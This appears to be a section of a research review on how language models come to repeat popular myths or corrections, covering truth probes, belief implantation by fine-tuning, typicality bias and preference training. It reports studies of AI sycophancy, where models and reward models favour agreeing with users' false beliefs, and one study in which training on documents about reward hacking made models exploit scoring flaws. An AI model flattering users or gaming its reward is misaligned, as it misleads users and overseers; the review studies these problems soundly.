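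More recent tests still find errors. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models blocking user requests that only mention harmful procedures. Classifiers can also make the opposite mistake and let abuse through. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple classifiers on mixed Hindi and English posts in which abuse and condemnation of abuse contained the same slurs. The best classifier flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 abusive posts.

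Language models are particularly weak at handling denials. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. In the models the paper examined, some components suppress the original answer while others promote an alternative, such as "Paris". If the suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer. Models that make this mistake with short questions can hardly be relied on to notice every denial in a long article.

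### Beliefs that the text only implies

A document can also teach a belief that it never states. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable, worthless or lovable. Words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the replies.

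The team then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7 per cent to between 31 and 41 per cent. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect. The change also spread to factual questions that both versions of a model could answer, where the version trained to be "incapable" chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one.

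Attributing the reactions to someone else weakened the effect but did not remove it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose by 22.0 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a person called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Across three models, the reported versions kept between half and about four fifths of the effect. These results concern beliefs about the self, and may not hold for claims about knuckles or gravity. The formats also differed in ways other than whose thoughts they contained.

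Descriptions of behaviour can have a similar influence. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of this, yet they could make the models do it more or less often.

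### Narrow training and the web

Like the training on false capitals, these experiments concentrate on one subject and come after a model's ordinary training. Five million tokens, the upper end of the range in which belief emerged, would be one part in three million of a 15-trillion-token corpus. A 2025 essay, *narrow finetuning is different*, points out that when the training set is narrow, the loss doesn't cover most of a model's behaviour, so nothing discourages odd side effects. Slocum's models, for instance, tended to bring up the implanted subject in loosely related conversations until the team adjusted the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns that such models may be unrealistic substitutes for more broadly trained ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an implanted belief may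 be role-play or appear only in some contexts, so the word "belief" needs care too.

Fiction gives some reason to think that a model is less likely to learn a falsehood as fact when other training text identifies it as false. Novels describe Hogwarts as if it existed, with no disclaimer on each page. Yet when Sutradhar and Roger asked whether various things were real or fictional, the original model could tell real entities from well-known fictional ones such as Hogwarts, probably because its corpus also contained reviews and encyclopedia articles that discuss the books as fiction. Fine-tuning on a single false claim made the model worse at this test. A myth surrounded by thousands of independent rebuttals may therefore be less likely to mislead a model than the disclaimer experiment implies, because the rebuttals identify the myth as false, as reviews identify a novel as fiction.

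### Writing warnings and fact-checks

None of these studies pretrained a large model on warnings written in different ways, so any advice to writers is inference. Writers are probably safest stating the truth in a sentence that makes sense without the myth. A model that learns only the sentence "People who crack their knuckles get arthritis no more often than others" still learns the correction. A page that states the myth in a bold heading and adds "False" underneath shows the model the myth before the correction.

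Replacing a false account also seems to work better than labelling it as false. Tian and Rizoiu report that in the bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected posts never repeated the arson story when asked for a public briefing, while models trained on the original posts repeated it in seven of nine answers. The word "arrests" spread the story even when it appeared beside the correct number, so a fact-check has to replace the misleading description as well as the wrong figure.

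A writer describing a dangerous stunt can name the injury before the action and leave out the steps. "Metal across a plug's prongs can cause a fire" includes the warning in the same sentence. Parents may still need enough detail to recognise the stunt, and giving them that detail matters more than how the text might affect a future model.

Explicit wording may also help a fact-check get into the training corpus. If developers filter training text with detectors like those tested in 2024, they are more likely to discard a politely worded rebuttal as misinformation than an explicit one.

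## Whether models keep truth and advisability apart from common opinion

A model that has learned both a myth and its correction may store some sign of which one is true. If so, developers might be able to detect it even when the model gives the wrong answer. Researchers look for this sign in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The evidence on whether models distinguish advisable actions from common ones comes mostly from their answers.

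### Training a truth classifier

The usual tool is a linear classifier, which researchers often call a probe. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained one on 800 true and 800 false statements. They gave each statement to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded one layer's activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. This produces a list of 8,192 numbers, h, for each statement. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

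P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to give true statements high probabilities and false ones low probabilities.

With 8,192 weights and only 1,600 statements, a classifier could fit almost any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training statements means little. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the classifier on new topics, for example by training it on statements about cities and testing it on statements about chemical elements. Sturgeon and colleagues used this kind of test to choose which layer to read, leaving out one set of statements at a time. Classifiers can also work on some new sentence forms. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on simple statements still worked when "and" or "or" joined two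 of them, though less well with "or".

A classifier that succeeds on a new topic has learned more than facts about cities, but it may have learned some property other than truth that true statements share across topics. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work in which classifiers trained only on affirmative sentences mixed up truth with whether a sentence was affirmative or negative. Adding negative sentences to the training set separated the two. If the model answers truthfully in every training example, the classifier may also learn to detect the answer the model is about to give instead of the correct one.

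### Truth or common belief

Popularity is harder to rule out as an explanation for a truth classifier's success. A classifier that detected only familiar statements would do well on an ordinary test, because many people write that Paris is in France and hardly anyone writes that it is in Japan. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes the "truth" that models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data".

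To tell the two apart, researchers need statements whose truth does not match how true they sound. These examples come from Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*:

| | Sounds true | Sounds false |
|---|---|---|
| True | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury |
| False | Frogs are reptiles | The Renaissance began in Japan |

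If a test contains 900 statements like the ones about the Eiffel Tower and the Renaissance, and 100 like the ones about Mercury and frogs, a classifier that tracks only how true a statement sounds would score 90 per cent overall while getting all of the last 100 wrong. Researchers therefore have to report results for surprising truths and popular myths separately from the rest.

Even then, a model may fail on Mercury simply because it never learned the fact. A surprising fact can also be common in the corpus, because trivia lists repeat it, and many pages about frogs call them amphibians. Whether a claim sounds true to people is only a rough guide to its frequency in the training text, so a stricter test would count how often each side appears there.

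Falsehoods that people used to believe provide another test of the objection. For each of 15 characters, most of them historical figures, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote 120 statements that are false today but would probably have been accepted by the character. One statement for Darwin was that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. The team scaled the classifier's output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. In versions of Llama trained to play the characters, the outdated beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted then and are still true. The training raised the score for outdated beliefs by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand.

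The classifier therefore placed these beliefs on the false side, but much closer to the middle than the average falsehood. This could be a trace of their former popularity, though modern text mostly mentions the aether as a discarded theory. Claims about the aether may also be harder to classify than simple claims about cities.

### How a truth signal could form without labels

Pretraining text isn't labelled as true or false, so a model would learn to represent truth only if doing so helped it predict text. In an early account of how it might help, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested that accurate writers resemble each other, for example in their formal style or in the facts they agree on. A model that learned to recognise this cluster, or "persona", could predict that its members would also be accurate on other subjects.

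They tested the idea on Alpaca, an early open assistant, with *TruthfulQA*. A classifier could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful using only its activations for the question. The classifier reached about 65 per cent on F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The team then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. Truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human judges. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't help.

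The training and test questions had no facts in common, so Alpaca could not have learned the test answers from the training answers. It could still have learned a habit of answering "no", since Joshi and colleagues note that many of the questions assume something false and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, which was within the margin of error.

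To control how reliable each author was, the team trained small models on equations from invented authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. In one version, two authors used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20 per cent of the time. A classifier could then predict whether the model's next answer would be true. This was harder when each author was reliable on a different set of operators, so the signal depended on authors being consistently accurate or inaccurate. But a real health website may be right about most things and still repeat the myth about knuckles. A model that relied on clusters of authors could then treat the myth as more credible because it appears in a mostly accurate source.

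Ravfogel and colleagues propose a mechanism that requires only that false statements tend to appear in the same documents, so that one falsehood makes another more likely. The statements need not share a style. To check whether falsehoods cluster this way, they used news articles in which annotators had labelled each mentioned event by whether it had happened. Of the mentions labelled with certainty, 2.09 per cent were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, the chance that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

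This is only indirect evidence about misinformation, because a "false" mention need not be an inaccurate claim. For example, an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place mentions an event that did not happen.

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a minimal model to show how such clustering could produce a truth signal. Each training example had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. Using the first pair to work out which kind of example this was helped the model predict the last attribute. With a very large number of possible attributes, this knowledge reduces the average loss by

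H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are correct, 0.72 bits when 80 per cent are, and 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. A model therefore has little pressure to track truth when nearly all the text is accurate.

The network first memorised which attribute went with each subject. Later in training, it also began to combine the memorised attribute with the one it had just read in a way that made matching attributes partly cancel out, leaving a smaller vector. The next step rescaled every vector to the same length, which made the prediction of the second attribute sharper after a match than after a mismatch. The same difference allowed a linear classifier to separate true examples from false ones.

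In this model, however, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in the training data. If most passages said that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the correction would count as the mismatch. The mechanism could therefore produce a popularity signal that looks like a truth signal on any test where the popular claims are also the true ones. A larger model might use related knowledge to distinguish the two, but the minimal model had none.

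### Truth and "truthiness" during pretraining

Wen and colleagues tested whether models shift from favouring what sounds true to favouring what is true as pretraining continues. They used two model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, whose developers had published many intermediate versions. Each prompt began with correctly labelled examples of obviously true or false statements. The model then had to label a surprising truth or a common misconception. There were 287 surprising truths, each preceded by 8 examples, and 277 misconceptions, each preceded by 100. The team compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False", so badly formatted answers could not affect the score.

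The labelled examples fit two rules equally well: answer "True" if the statement is true, or answer "True" if it sounds true. The same ambiguity makes truth classifiers hard to interpret. The test therefore shows which rule a model follows, provided the model knows the facts.

The models switched back and forth between the two rules rather than moving steadily towards truth, even after training on trillions of tokens. Such changes can be abrupt, as a related arithmetic test shows. The answers to the example problems happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the final problem broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model got 81 per cent of these problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The swings on the truth test may have been smaller.

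Random noise is an unlikely explanation for the swings, since the same models' accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable. One more training step hardly changed the results, and averaging the weights of five versions reduced the swings on the arithmetic test without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods compete for limited capacity with simpler patterns learned earlier, and that recent training text may influence which the model uses. Larger models used the general method more often, but they also switched between the two, mainly on harder tasks.

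One version's score on a test of myths is therefore weak evidence about the versions saved before and after it. But the experiment measured only answers, so the model's activations could still contain a steadier truth signal. It also covered only pretraining, and developers would train the model further before releasing it as an assistant.

### Familiar fiction

Fiction provides claims that are familiar but not true of the real world. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from a children's cartoon. It compares these with statements about invented places that no model should have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

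They asked 21 open models to judge real, true statements, first without any context and then after 100 fictional or invented ones. The table gives the median share of true statements that a model accepted the first time but not the second:

| Statements shown first | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, two versions | 51% and 53% | 49% and 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and correct within the story | 17% | 29% |

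Familiar untrue statements changed the models' answers less than unfamiliar ones. To look inside the models, the team retrained a truth classifier, labelling the fictional or invented statements as true along with the real truths. The new classifiers rejected less than 2 per cent of the real statements about cities that the original had accepted, and less than 8 per cent of the definitions.

The classifiers changed far less than the answers, but the two tests are not equivalent. A hundred strange sentences in a prompt can make a model misinterpret the question, while a classifier with thousands of weights has enough capacity to fit new labels. Fiction is also an imperfect substitute for myth, because plenty of text identifies Hogwarts and Bikini Bottom as fictional, whereas people who believe a myth state it as fact. The models may therefore handle familiar fiction well and still treat a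 widely believed falsehood as true.

### The average and the ideal

Knowing which statements are true is not enough to give good advice. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) found in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* that models do not fully separate what is usual from what is ideal.

Researchers told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, with a grade for each person from A+ to D−. They then asked for the average and, in separate prompts, for a sample number of hours. The listed hours averaged about 45. When fewer hours earned better grades, GPT-4 reported an average of 44.99, but its samples averaged 36.50.

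Sivaprasad and colleagues measure this shift as

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

where A is the average the model reports, S is its sample and I is the ideal. The last term is +1 if the ideal is below the average and −1 if it is above, so α is positive whenever the sample moves towards the ideal. In this case, α is 44.99 − 36.50, or 8.49 hours. When more hours earned better grades, the samples moved up instead, but α was only 1.78. When the best grades went to people near the average, the samples stayed there too.

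Models are generally poor at random sampling, a weakness that *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces to post-training. Poor sampling alone would not explain why the numbers moved in whichever direction the grades favoured. But the two shifts differed in size, which suggests that the grades were not the only influence.

The team found the same tendency for real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Of 500 quantities, 444 had usable answers and different values for the average and the ideal. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of its average for 304 of these, or 68 per cent. The tendency also appeared before post-training, with a figure of 73 per cent for the base version of Llama 3 70B, compared with 78 per cent for the assistant version.

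GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. The recovery time it gave as ideal was shorter than the one it gave as average in 30 cases, and its estimate fell on the ideal side of the average in 26. A hospital that used such estimates could expect patients to recover sooner than they would.

Frequency matching alone would not produce this pattern, because the samples are closer to the ideal than the model's own account of the average is. The error is also the reverse of a popularity error, since an ideal distorts a description rather than a common practice becoming a recommendation. The experiment could not detect a popularity error because it used the model's own ideal as the reference point, and α would not show whether common practice had already influenced that ideal. People may not share these ideals, either. The correlation between the shifts in GPT-4's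 answers and those in people's answers to similar questions was −0.02.

### Predicting an outcome and recommending one

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario has two candidates with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. For each scenario, one prompt asks the model who is likely to be chosen, and another asks who should be.

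Because discrimination is well documented, a realistic prediction may favour the privileged candidate. For recommendations, the benchmark treats equal treatment as the target, though the team acknowledges that some theories of justice would favour the marginalised candidate. The main score is

separation = share of equal recommendations − share of equal predictions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally in 79 per cent of its recommendations and about 24 per cent of its predictions, which gives a separation of +0.55, the highest of the six models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.14.

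In most areas, GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally whether it was asked to predict or to recommend, so it often failed to predict a difference that research has documented. Its negative score therefore does not mean that it recommended discrimination. A model making a popularity error would predict that the privileged candidate will be chosen, then recommend that candidate because such candidates usually are chosen. To find that error, researchers also need to know which candidate the model favours when it treats them unequally.

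Some recommendations seemed to favour the privileged candidate because the main tests always listed that candidate first. When the team reversed the order, all six models tended to pick whoever came first. When the results for both orders were averaged, every model favoured the marginalised candidate in hiring.

The scores also depend heavily on wording. Removing one word, such as "should" or "likely", from a simplified prompt changed a model's average separation by up to 0.46. In hiring and housing, the recommendation prompt told the model to select one candidate, which discouraged equal treatment. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to +0.02.

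This sensitivity matters for advice because people often ask for it without using the word "should". Someone who asks "What do people take for a fever?" may want to know what to take. A model that recognises requests for advice only by that word could describe common practice, and the user could reasonably treat the description as a recommendation. The benchmark does not test such questions, and models may have had more training on fairness than on home remedies.

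### What a separate signal would guarantee

If a classifier could use a model's activations to reliably tell surprising truths from popular myths on topics it had not seen, those activations would have to contain information that separates the two. Developers could then use the classifier to flag suspect answers. Ravfogel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changing a model's activations along the truth direction made its answers more truthful, so the signal can influence what a model writes.

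Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to take on characters with outdated beliefs, using 300 question-and-answer examples for each character. The trained models identified themselves as the character in 98 per cent of tests, but the truth score for the character's outdated beliefs hardly moved. When the team inserted one of these beliefs into a model's answer and then challenged it, the model defended the belief only 14 per cent of the time.

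A more intensive kind of character training raised the truth score by 0.12 on the same scale. This was far too little for the classifier to rate the beliefs as true, yet the models trained this way defended them 62 per cent of the time. A model can therefore repeat and even defend a falsehood while the classifier, reading its activations, still rates the claim as more false than true, and a developer who checked only the activations would miss this behaviour.

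The signal can also be wrong when nearly every source repeats the same mistake and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it, because the model then has no evidence to learn the truth from.

Even an accurate truth signal would not show whether an action is advisable. It would not have stopped Alexa from reading out the penny challenge, because the sentence was accurate. A signal for advisability would also have to reflect who is asking and how much harm a mistake would do. Bhargava and colleagues measured only behaviour and make no claim about the models' internal reasoning, so their results do not show whether the models have such a signal.

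## How training on human judgements changes the weight of common opinion

Preference training, the part of post-training that rewards the answers judges prefer, changes how often a model gives a myth or its correction. Judges who know the truth, or who follow written rules that ask for it, can make the model give the correction more often than a popular myth, even if the correction is rare in the training data. Judges who find familiar text more convincing make the model repeat the myth more often.

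### From comparisons to new probabilities

Preference training usually starts with a model that developers have already trained on example answers. In the standard procedure, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) outline in *Position*, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores.

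The reward model usually assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point more than B, judges should choose A 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent with a two-point lead. Truth affects the scores only as far as it affected the judges' choices.

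An assistant trained only to get high scores could drift into strange text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, whose strength is β, for moving away from the earlier model's probabilities. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ earlier probability × exp(r/β)

Suppose the earlier model answers a question falsely 70 per cent of the time and truthfully 30 per cent. With β at 1, the true answer's share rises to 54 per cent if it scores one point higher than the false one, and falls to 14 per cent if it scores one point lower. A smaller β gives the judges more influence, so at 0.5 a one-point lead for the true answer would raise its share to 76 per cent.

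The starting share also matters. If the earlier model gives the true answer only 1 per cent of the time, the same one-point lead at a β of 1 raises it to 2.7 per cent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the change shrinks towards zero when the earlier model almost always gives one kind of answer. Preference training can therefore do little to promote a correction that the model hardly ever produces, and judges would seldom see that correction among the sampled answers. For the same reason, training that favours a false answer has little effect on a model that already gives the true one almost every time.

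### What judges reward

When people choose between two answers, they favour both accuracy and agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness and politeness. They estimated how much each quality affected which answer people had chosen. People were more likely to choose an answer if it was truthful or if it matched the user's beliefs, and matching beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. No single quality changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

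Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma's team tested whether written instructions could reduce it, using the reward model from the training of Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant. They sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They then repeated this with a request for truthful answers added to the start of the conversation given to the reward model. The answers selected with the request were consistently less sycophantic, so the reward model could favour truthful answers more than it did by default.

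Written rules can also encourage agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) chose 20 values that might lead a model judge to reward agreement, including supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model with scoring rules that emphasised these values and, separately, with rules that played them down. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The team had selected the values to find such an effect, and values chosen at random sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

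Some ratings may not express a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. These ratings concerned harm rather than truth, but a rater judging the truth of a claim they have never heard of still has to choose an answer, and may choose the one that sounds familiar.

### Typicality bias

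Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference for familiar text typicality bias. They point to psychological research showing that people like things they have met before and tend to judge easily processed text as more truthful. Their model of the reward is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here y is an answer to the prompt x, and r_true is its real quality. The earlier model's probability for the answer, π_ref, stands in for familiarity. The strength of the bias is α, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result gives

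π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The noise cancels out, and the bias becomes an exponent on the earlier probability. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. For two equally good answers with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69 and 31 per cent. Sampling from the earlier model at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect, but preference training builds it into the model's weights.

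Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on tasks such as writing jokes, where many answers are equally good. When the choice is between a myth and its correction, quality also matters. The table uses the 70–30 example again, with β at 1. Its first column gives the share of judges who would choose the correction if both answers were equally familiar.

| Judges choosing the correction on quality alone | Final share of the correction, no typicality bias | Final share of the correction, α = 1 |
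|---|---|---|
| 27% | 14% | 6% |
| 50% | 30% | 16% |
| 73% | 54% | 33% |
| 88% | 76% | 58% |

Judges who mostly recognise the truth still make the correction more frequent when they have this bias, but the myth can remain the more common answer. In the third row, the correction gains only 3 points, compared with 24 without the bias.

To measure the bias, Zhang's team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and measured each answer's probability under two large base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

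In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because most of the datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the more probable answers may simply have been better. In one of them, GPT-4 made the choices, so not all of the results reflect human taste.

The estimates of α can't go directly into the formula, because Zhang's team measured the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 50 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to only about 0.011 on the total. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 1.11, and a 60–40 split becomes 61–39. For answers of five tokens, the same calculation gives about 70–30. There is good evidence that the bias exists, but its effect on long answers could be much smaller than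 the example with α equal to β suggests.

### Model judges

Developers often use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) found that such judges can have a "familiar knowledge bias". When an instruction involved an idiom or a well-known fact, the judges tended to choose familiar text over the answer that followed the instruction. The memo trap task shows the same weakness in models that write answers.

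Park's team trained one judge on 268,000 existing preferences and another on the same data plus 8,504 examples in which the worse answer had an appealing style but contained serious errors. The second judge was more resistant to the biases the team tested. Adding well-chosen examples can therefore make a judge rely less on style, at least when the people building the dataset can recognise the errors.

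Post-training could create a self-reinforcing cycle if it taught models to prefer predictable text as well as to write it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) looked for this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version, from the base model to the finished assistant, wrote 20 short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. The study measured each story's predictability by another model's average loss per token.

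Post-training made the models' writing 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token in OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 per cent in Zephyr. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, no post-trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

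Story length and presentation order also influenced the judges more after training, and the judges could no longer reliably say which text was "more creative". One Zephyr judge chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87 per cent of the time.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training changes a model's own preferences, so their result does not contradict the evidence of typicality bias in people's ratings. It suggests that post-training does not automatically make a model judge favour common text more. But a preference for predictable fiction may differ from a preference for popular claims, and both families are small.

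### Fewer different answers

Post-training often makes a model repeat one answer where the earlier model would have given several. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 *TruthfulQA* questions from a post-trained model. Software that compared spelling put all ten answers in a single group on 40 per cent of the questions, and a method that compared meaning did so on 79 per cent.

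In a subset of 200 questions, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten similar answers to 1 per cent of the questions, and the assistant version did so for 28.5 per cent. The share was much lower for assistants from other model families, at 5.5 per cent for a small Llama assistant and 0.5 per cent for Tulu 3, which is openly documented. How much variety a model loses therefore depends heavily on how developers train it.

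These figures show that asking a model again is a poor way to check its answer, since it can give the same answer ten times and still be wrong. They don't show that the models settled on the popular answer, because Liu counted repeated answers whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities of individual tokens gave a little information about errors, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

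Preference training causes only part of the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of poems by a larger Tulu 3 model from 0 to 100 per cent. The score fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 after training on example answers, so more than half of the variety was lost before preference training began. It then fell to 10.8 after direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In Zephyr, by contrast, Liu found that more of the repetition appeared during preference training. The share of questions with ten similar answers rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent after training on example answers, then to 4 per cent after preference training.

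Further training does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers can be less or more varied than the target and that training on example answers can correct both problems.

A model may retain the frequencies it learned in pretraining even when its answers no longer show them. When asked to name a US state, models repeatedly chose California or Texas. But when Zhang's team asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list the states with a probability for each, the average probabilities closely matched how often the names occurred in RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found a similar gap between the distributions models described and the answers they gave. On prompts that called for an even spread of answers, models gave the same option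 more than 94 per cent of the time. Asking for several answers with probabilities can recover answers the model would otherwise omit, but a high probability may still reflect how common an answer is in the corpus.

### Agreeing with a user's false belief

People often state popular myths to an assistant as their own beliefs. Repetition in the corpus then favours the myth, and the judges' preference for answers that agree with the user may favour it too. Sharma and colleagues tested the second influence with 266 misconceptions, including that cracking knuckles causes arthritis and that going out with wet hair causes colds. About half came from *TruthfulQA* and a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them.

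In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The team compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. This suggests that much of the 95 per cent result came from a preference for detailed answers.

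The team also asked five crowdworkers without internet access to compare each correction and its explanation with an answer that agreed with the misconception. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, and actual users may be less impartial. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI that gave them again.

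Sharma's team deliberately made the test severe by generating 4,096 agreeing answers to each misconception and keeping the one that another reward model scored highest. An ordinary assistant's agreement would usually be less persuasive. The team also warns that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

In a final test, Claude 2's reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. This reduced sycophancy overall, but for the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

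The most recent re-test, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues in October 2026, examined three collections of human preferences instead of repeating the misconception experiment. The team used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. When judging whether an answer agreed inappropriately, the model matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

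HH-RLHF, which Sharma's team had also studied, contains choices by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
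|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The 2023 finding has held in a weaker form. People still choose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, but the two answers are usually equally agreeable, and part of the preference is for agreement with correct claims. Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement with bad moral claims, while Community Alignment's participants slightly preferred disagreement. The preference evidently depends a great deal on who judges and what developers ask them to judge. The paper's main breakdown doesn't list false factual claims separately, so it provides little evidence about the case closest to a popular myth.

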